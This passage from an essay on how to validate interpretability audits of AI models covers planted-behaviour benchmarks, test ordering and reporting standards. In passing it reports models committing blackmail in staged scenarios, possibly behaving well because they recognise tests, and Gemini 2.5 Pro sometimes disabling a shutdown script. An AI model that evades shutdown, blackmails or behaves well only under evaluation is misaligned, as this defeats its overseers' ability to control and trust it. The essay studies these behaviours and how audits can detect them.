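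*AuditBench* measures how often an auditor finds the truth, but not how many false claims it makes. The agent made ten predictions in each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. If a successful run contains one correct prediction, a success rate of 58% means that about 6% of the predictions are correct. Some of the others may describe quirks that Llama already had, but a report listing all ten would still be mostly wrong. Tools can also add false claims. Under honesty steering, the models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those leads.

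Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, also found that tools helped in some cases and hurt in others. They trained 163 medical models with biases about a patient's sex, age or race, then had an agent look for the bias. All three white-box tools improved recovery on the race models, but steering lowered it by 0.21 points on a 1-to-5 scale on the age models. Black-box success rose with the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (rank correlation 0.79). A high score can therefore reflect how often the model mentions its bias rather than the quality of the auditor's method.

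### How far planted behaviours resemble natural ones

A planted behaviour can be easier or harder to find depending on how the model was trained. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models. Within each group, they adjusted the training until the models showed the habit about equally often. White-box tools still did much better on some models than on others.

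Two results suggest that the usual benchmarks are too easy. When the researchers mixed the habit into a normal stage of training instead of adding it at the end, the tools often did worse. The tools did much worse on models that had picked up the habit by learning from another model's answers. Both methods are arguably closer to how a real model acquires an unwanted habit than brief training on that habit alone.

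Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Wang and colleagues describe two models that express the same false beliefs about baking at the same rate, but one of them also repeats itself in ordinary conversation. They also re-examined models from *Pando* (2026), a benchmark in which each model follows a known decision rule. The released models' written reasoning scored 46.7% as natural as the original model's.

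One of their remedies is to average the weights of the trained and original models:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

In one age-bias model, the bias was as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1. Moving q towards 0 raised medical accuracy from 82% to 97% of the original model's. But more natural models were not consistently easier or harder to audit. Race models with higher medical accuracy tended to show clearer internal signs of the bias, while sex models that conversed better tended to show weaker signs. These correlations don't show that the damage caused the difference.

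Natural behaviours may differ in a more basic way. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, when they showed Gemma-3-27B code with the function randomNum(max, min), it misstated the range of the results in 26 of 30 answers. After they renamed the parameters a and b, it did so in 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

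They turned thousands of such cases into claims of the form "this edit would change the behaviour". A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. They left out claims in between. An agent then judged each claim from the transcript, with or without a white-box tool.

An SAE, an activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder all failed to improve on the transcript alone, across two target models and agents from three companies. The tools' outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the true claims.

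Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier because they leave something out of place. If a model with a secret word has "moon" in its activations and nobody has mentioned the moon, the word stands out. In the randomNum case, the cause was already in the prompt, so nothing stood out. They also found that Claude Opus, given only a description of the behaviour, could guess the cause in all four case studies published with the natural language autoencoder, including the one about Russian replies.

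This is a strong but narrow negative result for those tools. The agent could read the activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The study also kept only behaviours that a clean edit can explain. This may exclude a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, since any edit that makes a scenario look less like a test also changes the scenario.

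Success on planted behaviours therefore shows that a method can work, but probably overstates how often it will work on behaviours that arose naturally. A method that fails on planted behaviours is unlikely to do better on natural ones.

### An order of testing

Cheap tests should come first if they reject many false claims. For independent tests, the cheapest order runs them by

cost / probability of rejecting the claim,

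starting with the smallest. Suppose, again for illustration, that a set of hard negatives costs 1 unit and rejects half of all claims, while an intervention study costs 10 units and rejects 70%. Running the negatives first costs 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 units per claim on average, and running the intervention first costs 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 10.3.

Real costs are scarce in the literature. Karvonen and colleagues give one of the few, $1–2 for a complete investigation of 5 to 15 prompt edits. The order below rests on the table of false claims and on what each test requires:

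| Step | What it requires | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Try the test on known positives | A few cases with a known answer | Without this, a failure at any later step may mean nothing |
| 2. Hard negatives, with some paraphrases | New prompts and one run of the model on each | Negatives caught all five false claims on which someone tried them |
| 3. Random baseline | Little for scrambled labels, but a new SAE for a random model | Caught six claims, only one of which negatives had also caught |
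| 4. Prompt edits that the claim says should change the behaviour | Many sampled answers, but no internal access | Tests a claimed cause before the more difficult work on internals |
| 5. Intervention with a scrambled-label control | Internal access and edits of equal size | Caught two claims that had passed an ordinary intervention |
| 6. Search of the model's training data | The developer's cooperation | Can reveal memorised scenarios, which the other steps may miss |

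The check of a probe's training prompts belongs in step 2, because auditors who built the probe already have those prompts. Testing paraphrases takes little enough effort to include there too, but passing those tests should count only as weak evidence.

The steps needed depend on the claim. For a claim that the model learned to represent something, steps 1 to 3 matter most, and the random baseline has to be a model with random weights. For a claim about what a feature stands for, hard negatives are the main test, and the auditor should also compare the feature with neighbouring ones. Interventions come late in the sequence because they can't correct a wrong label.

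A claim that the model used a feature needs all of the first five steps. The ordinary intervention did worst on the false claims, so it should never be used alone. The scrambled-label control helps, but it can't show which route the effect took. To find the route, the auditor also has to patch the whole component and repeat the search with random weights in it, which exposed the GPT-2 direction.

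Claims about prediction can skip the interventions and rely on error rates, with hard negatives from the setting where someone will use the signal.

Claims that something is absent need the tests in reverse order, because the danger is missing something that is there, and baselines and negatives guard against false positives. The auditor should begin with models that have the behaviour, trained into them by several methods, and count how often the search finds it. The auditor can then use a probe trained directly on the activations to check for what an SAE misses, and ablations with later components held fixed to check for backup components.

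An alarming claim that survives the first three steps may already justify delaying a release while the slower tests run.

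## Proposed rules for reporting

A claim that has passed its tests can still mislead readers if the auditor words it too strongly or omits what they didn't check. In 2026, researchers published several proposals for avoiding this. Most concern research papers rather than audits, so auditors have to adapt them.

### Matching words to evidence

Joshi and colleagues would match every claim to one of three levels of causal question, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

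| Level | In the office case | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Is the "test" feature stronger when the model declines? | Probes, feature activations |
| Intervention | Does ablating the feature make blackmail more common? | Ablation, patching, steering |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have committed blackmail in this run without the feature? | An intervention, plus an account of what stays fixed |

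Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. An audit can easily break this rule by using ablation to support a claim such as "The model declined because it took the scenario for a test." This is a counterfactual claim about particular runs, but ablation measures only an average effect across runs.

Suppose ablating the feature raises the blackmail rate from 2% to 10%, and suppose the edit removes the model's recognition of the test and nothing else. Let q be the share of runs in which the model declines but would have committed blackmail without the feature. The 10% consists of q plus the runs with blackmail either way. Those make up between 0% and 2% of all runs, so q is between 8% and 10%. Since the model declines in 98% of runs, the feature made the difference in

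8/98 to 10/98, or about 8–10%

of the runs in which it declined. In the rest, it would have declined anyway. A report that explained the model's good behaviour by its suspicion would be wrong about roughly nine runs in ten, even though the effect is real.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study to measure how often papers break the rule. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 186 claims from 50 papers, and the wording exceeded the evidence in 53.5% of those it could score. Typically, a paper had patched some components and then called them "the circuit", which suggests they are the only one. The share fell to 47% when the researchers excused such conventional phrases, and to about 42% when the same model rated the claims again with a fixed prompt. Ratings from seven language models agreed only moderately on the level of the wording. Hedging did not change the level, so "may encode" counted the same as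 "encodes". The study measures how a reader could interpret the wording, not whether the findings are false.

Their seven-item checklist for authors is more lenient than the study, because it treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, while the study treats it as a counterfactual claim. If an author trained a probe and wrote "the model encodes evaluation awareness," the sentence would pass the checklist but be two levels too strong by the study's standard. An auditor can avoid "encodes" and report what the probe did. The researchers estimate that checking the wording of all the claims with Opus 4.5 costs $88, or under 50 cents each.

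Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence instead of the wording, separately for four kinds of claim about SAE features:

| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the feature stands for | Selected examples that activate it | Correct predictions on new positives and negatives | Hard negatives, counterexamples, comparison with similar features |
| Prediction | A correlation in the training data | Accuracy on held-out data, against a baseline | Success in new settings, calibration, checks for confounding and leaked data |
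| Role in the mechanism | Features active together, or edits without proper controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Control for reconstruction error, tests of other pathways |
| Control of behaviour | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with other abilities checked | Matched baselines, side effects, robustness and persistence |

This proposal is the most useful for an auditor because it requires different tests for different claims. However, "moderate" can sound more reassuring than it should. The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP moved the model's preference as predicted, so a claim that it is a mechanism could receive that grade. The table also has no row for claims that something is absent, which matter most when a company wants to release a model.

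*Interpretive Validity* (2026), from the Mechanistic Validity framework, requires authors to declare whether a claim concerns the problem a mechanism solves, the procedure it follows, or the weights and activations that carry it out. They must also test at least one alternative circuit and one alternative interpretation, or report that the question is open. No claim may go beyond its weakest supporting evidence. For example, an ablation alone allows an author to write that an attention head is necessary for a task, but not that it carries out a particular algorithm.

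The limit makes sense when a claim requires several things to be true. "The model declined because it recognised a test" is true only if the feature is labelled correctly and the model used it. If an auditor is 90% sure that the model uses the feature but only 60% sure of its label, they can't be more than 60% sure of the whole sentence. The limit makes less sense for evidence that only adds support, since a weak probe result shouldn't reduce confidence in a well-controlled ablation. The framework's examples allow stronger claims as evidence accumulates, so the limit probably applies only to evidence the claim requires.

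### Stating the assumptions

Accurate wording doesn't reveal what a causal conclusion takes for granted. Lin and Liu would require any paper with a causal claim to:

- state in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
- name the strategy that leads from the experiment to the cause;
- list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
- for each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion changes if it fails, or state what finding would count against it;
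- discuss what remains of the conclusion if the assumptions fail.

Some researchers argue that a successful patch shows what changed, but not why the change identifies the claimed mechanism. An audit report would therefore list the assumptions that connect the two. For the GPT-2 circuit that predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the list would include the assumption that patching doesn't activate a parallel circuit.

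Their evidence that papers omit such lists is weaker than it looks. One coder searched the main text of ten papers they had selected and found no section devoted to assumptions, although six papers discussed some assumptions. Two coders then found no such section in a set of 30 papers, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract would seldom reveal such a section, so this result adds little.

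The coders also disagreed a good deal. On how far a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer for 57% of papers. The usual correction for lucky agreement is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which came to 0.26. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. The number of papers that offered a validation score in place of an argument about causes was 19 or 26, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements.

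Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their proposal because it shows how hard it is to recognise disclosure in current papers. That is partly fair, but reviewers who enforced the rule might also disagree about whether an author had complied. Authors also can't disclose assumptions they haven't thought of. For example, Lin and Liu fault the paper on the Mary-and-John circuit for not engaging with the parallel-pathway problem, which Makelov and colleagues described only later. Lin and Liu's ready-made lists of assumptions for each method may therefore help more than a general duty to disclose.

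Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the work or slightly change the conditions, and predictive if it can be used to predict which inputs will cause trouble. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had already criticised the field for relying on intuition. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) proposes that reviewers ask whether a paper's claims are falsifiable.

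Lee and colleagues illustrate reproducibility with a translation model that has to choose a gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. If all doctors in the training data are men and all men are doctors, a neuron that leads to the masculine form could stand for "doctor" or for "male". The model may be biased if the neuron stands for "doctor", whereas a neuron for "male" simply expresses gender. Only inputs that separate the two, such as a sentence about a male nurse, can show which meaning is correct.

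Falsifiability alone is a weak standard, because every refuted claim was falsifiable. Reproducibility doesn't exclude false claims either, since a flawed method can give the same wrong answer every time. Prediction is the most demanding of the three standards, provided that rival explanations predict different results. For example, the explanations "test" and "fiction" predict different results for a test that reads like an ordinary tax question.

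### Who checks

Peer review often can't settle such questions. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a small network. Anyone relying on either paper had no warning of the problem until a third paper showed that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because their experimental methods differed.

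Lan and colleagues propose continuous review on a public platform. Researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and turn the lessons that hold up into guidelines. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on. If someone disproved an assumption, the platform would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert the people following them. Audit reports could use such a system. For example, it could have alerted readers of Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card when Anthropic disclosed that the model had been trained on prompts resembling honeypots.

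The proposals divide the work differently:

| Proposal | Main demand | Claims covered | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Wording no stronger than the causal level of the evidence | Claims about internals | The author, with a checklist |
| Lamsiyah and colleagues | Evidence graded by type of claim | Claims about SAE features | Anyone assessing a study |
| Mechanistic Validity | A declared level, tested alternatives and a limit on the claim | Claims about mechanisms | The author, sentence by sentence |
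| Lin and Liu | A numbered list of assumptions | Causal claims | Conference reviewers |
| Lee and colleagues | Claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive | Claims used to evaluate a model | Anyone who repeats the work |
| Lan and colleagues | A public record that others can correct | Published findings | Other researchers, later professional auditors |

None of these arrangements suits a confidential audit very well. Self-checking is weakest when the author has a stake in the result, and outsiders can't repeat an experiment on a model they can't access. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet gathered users for their platform. The nearest equivalent for a confidential audit would be a second team with the same access, assigned to refute the main claims before publication.

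### The pragmatic position

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind question how much a correct account of the mechanism matters. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they describe moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now measure progress by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on current models that stand in for a goal for future models. They also recommend trying simple methods first.

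Their main argument comes from experience. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and improved measures such as reconstruction error, but struggled to say what the improvements meant. It learned more from testing methods on tasks. It had expected SAE-based probes to generalize better to unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. In another project, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. They tested this explanation, without making any claim about the model's internals, by telling it that shutdown took priority. It then always complied.

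Nanda and colleagues also cite the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised misaligned actions from 0% to about 8%, as a case where partial understanding was enough. They are right if the question is whether the 0% score was robust, because the score changed when Anthropic suppressed certain directions, whatever those directions encode. But they also write that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness and that the model deliberately chose the ethical action to pass. These are label and use claims, and the experiment did not rule out other labels, such as fiction or alertness to fraud. They acknowledge that it is hard to show that a behaviour comes from awareness and not from side effects of the intervention. For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't report 8% as the model's true rate of misbehaviour.

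The usual objection to a proxy task is that it can stop tracking the goal. Nanda and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning. Suppose 95 of the 100 lies in a benchmark come with such an admission, but only 10% of lies in real use do. The detector then catches 95% of lies in the benchmark and 10% in real use, and a reader could not tell this from the benchmark score. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to check regularly for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, but give no rule for deciding when it has.

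Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations under which the model would pass the proxy but fail the goal. In a 2026 blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh worries that researchers who judge interpretability by whether a metric moves may stop asking whether they have learned anything about the model.

The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Nanda and colleagues count testing a mechanism's predictions as a proxy task. For example, if one direction controls refusal, ablating it should make the model comply with harmful requests. How much the disagreement matters depends mainly on what an auditor wants to claim. The pragmatists are right that task success is enough to support claims about prediction or control, though an auditor should remeasure a monitor's error rate whenever the model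 or its use changes. Task success isn't enough to show what a feature means, why the model acted, or that a hidden goal is absent, because a wrong explanation can produce the same success.

### What financial auditors have to show

Financial auditors also publish conclusions that most readers can't check. Under ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, they must obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence". The Irish regulator's version, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Much of the standard carries over:

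| In a financial audit | In an interpretability audit |
|---|---|
| More evidence may not make up for poor quality | Thousands of prompts from one template add little |
| Consistent evidence from different sources gives more assurance | A probe and a verbalizer that share a shortcut are not two sources |
| Inquiry alone ordinarily can't show that there is no material misstatement | Asking a model or its developer can't show that there is no hidden goal |
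| A document can prove that an asset exists without proving who owns it | A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it |
| Auditors must assess the reliability of information that the company produced | An auditor must examine a probe or SAE that the developer supplied |
| If sources conflict, auditors must decide what further work to do | The report should explain a disagreement between a probe and a verbalizer |
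| Management's refusal to provide information can itself be evidence | The report should record a refusal to search the training data |

Under the international auditing standard on fraud, auditors must not design procedures that favour either confirming or contradicting management's account (IAASB, *ISA 240 (Revised) Fraud Fact Sheet*, 2025). An interpretability auditor who looks only for examples that fit a label breaks the same rule.

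The comparison with financial auditing has limits. A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance, and accounting rules define what counts as a misstatement, but nobody can confirm a claim about what a model suspected. If interpretability auditors called their evidence "sufficient" without known error rates, they would be using the term without the practices that support it in financial auditing.

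Even the financial standard leaves the final decision to professional judgement, and the IAASB wants to keep it that way. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), open for comment until December 15, 2026, favours general principles over rules for particular technologies and puts more emphasis on the purpose of each procedure. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for the final text. General principles would suit interpretability too, because a rule about SAEs could be out of date within a year.

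The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for model evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For an interpretability claim, internal validity would depend mostly on baselines and controls, and external validity on whether the finding holds for new kinds of input. The direction in GPT-2's MLP still had an effect with new names and sentence templates, so its main weakness was internal. An evaluation could meet all three criteria and still be reported with too strong a conclusion, so auditors also need rules about wording.

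### One claim at three strengths

Here is how an auditor might report the office case, with invented figures:

| | Wording | Evidence it needs | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | "Feature 4012 was active on 91% of 300 staged scenarios and on 3% of 300 similar texts that were not tests." | New inputs, hard negatives and a search repeated with scrambled labels | How many features the auditor searched, and which kinds of non-test are missing |
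| Middle | "In this scenario, ablating feature 4012 raised the blackmail rate from 2% to 10%. Equally disruptive control edits raised it to 3%." | Fresh runs, and controls matched for disturbance | How many features, layers and strengths the auditor tried, and whether they checked the route and side effects |
| Strongest | "The model recognised this scenario as a test. In up to about one in ten of the runs in which it declined, it would otherwise have committed blackmail." | All of the above, plus counterexamples that separate tests from fiction and fraud, checks on the route, another SAE, and a search of the training data | Every test not run and the explanation it leaves open, plus the assumption that the edit removed only the recognition |

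The two weaker versions refer to the feature by its number because readers would take a label such as "the test-recognition feature" as established. An auditor can establish that the feature affects the behaviour without knowing what it represents, so the middle version isn't simply a stronger form of the weakest one.

The number of hypotheses matters because each one adds another chance of a false positive. To keep the chance of any false positive among 40 ablated features below 5%, each test needs a threshold of 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. If k of the B control edits have an effect at least as large as the feature's, then p = (1 + k) / (B + 1), so even a feature that beats every control needs at least 799 control edits to reach that threshold. Using some of the runs to choose one feature and the others to test it once takes far less work.

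The disclosures for the middle version might read: "We searched 73,728 features and ablated 40. We chose this feature using 500 runs and tested it once on 1,000 others. We did not try another SAE or check whether the effect occurs through the model's normal computation. The developer did not search the training data for us."

### Checklists and false confidence

Lan and colleagues warn that a completed checklist can make a weak claim look rigorous, so they want guidelines to be one consideration among many, not a definitive test. Lin and Liu expect some authors to write standard paragraphs that disclose nothing, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from routine ones.

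The claim about the direction in GPT-2's MLP is an example of a false claim that could comply with Lin and Liu's rules. The direction's discoverers would have to list their assumption about parallel circuits, but they could meet the requirement by describing a finding that would count against it, without looking for that finding. The list would help an expert who knew what to check, but it might reassure other readers even if no one had tested the assumption.

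A checklist is less likely to mislead if the auditor reports results instead of ticks. "Hard negatives: yes" could refer to ten easy examples, whereas "9 false alarms on 300 texts, none of them about AI safety tests" shows how strict the test was and what it didn't cover. If the auditor didn't run a test, the entry should say "not tested" and give the alternative explanation that remains possible.

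No published trial appears to have tested whether any of these rules reduces false claims or readers' trust in them. Researchers could run one by giving assessors reports on claims the researchers know to be true or false, some with a completed checklist and some without, and asking how confident the assessors are in each claim. If the checklist raised confidence in the false claims as much as in the true ones, the objection would be right.
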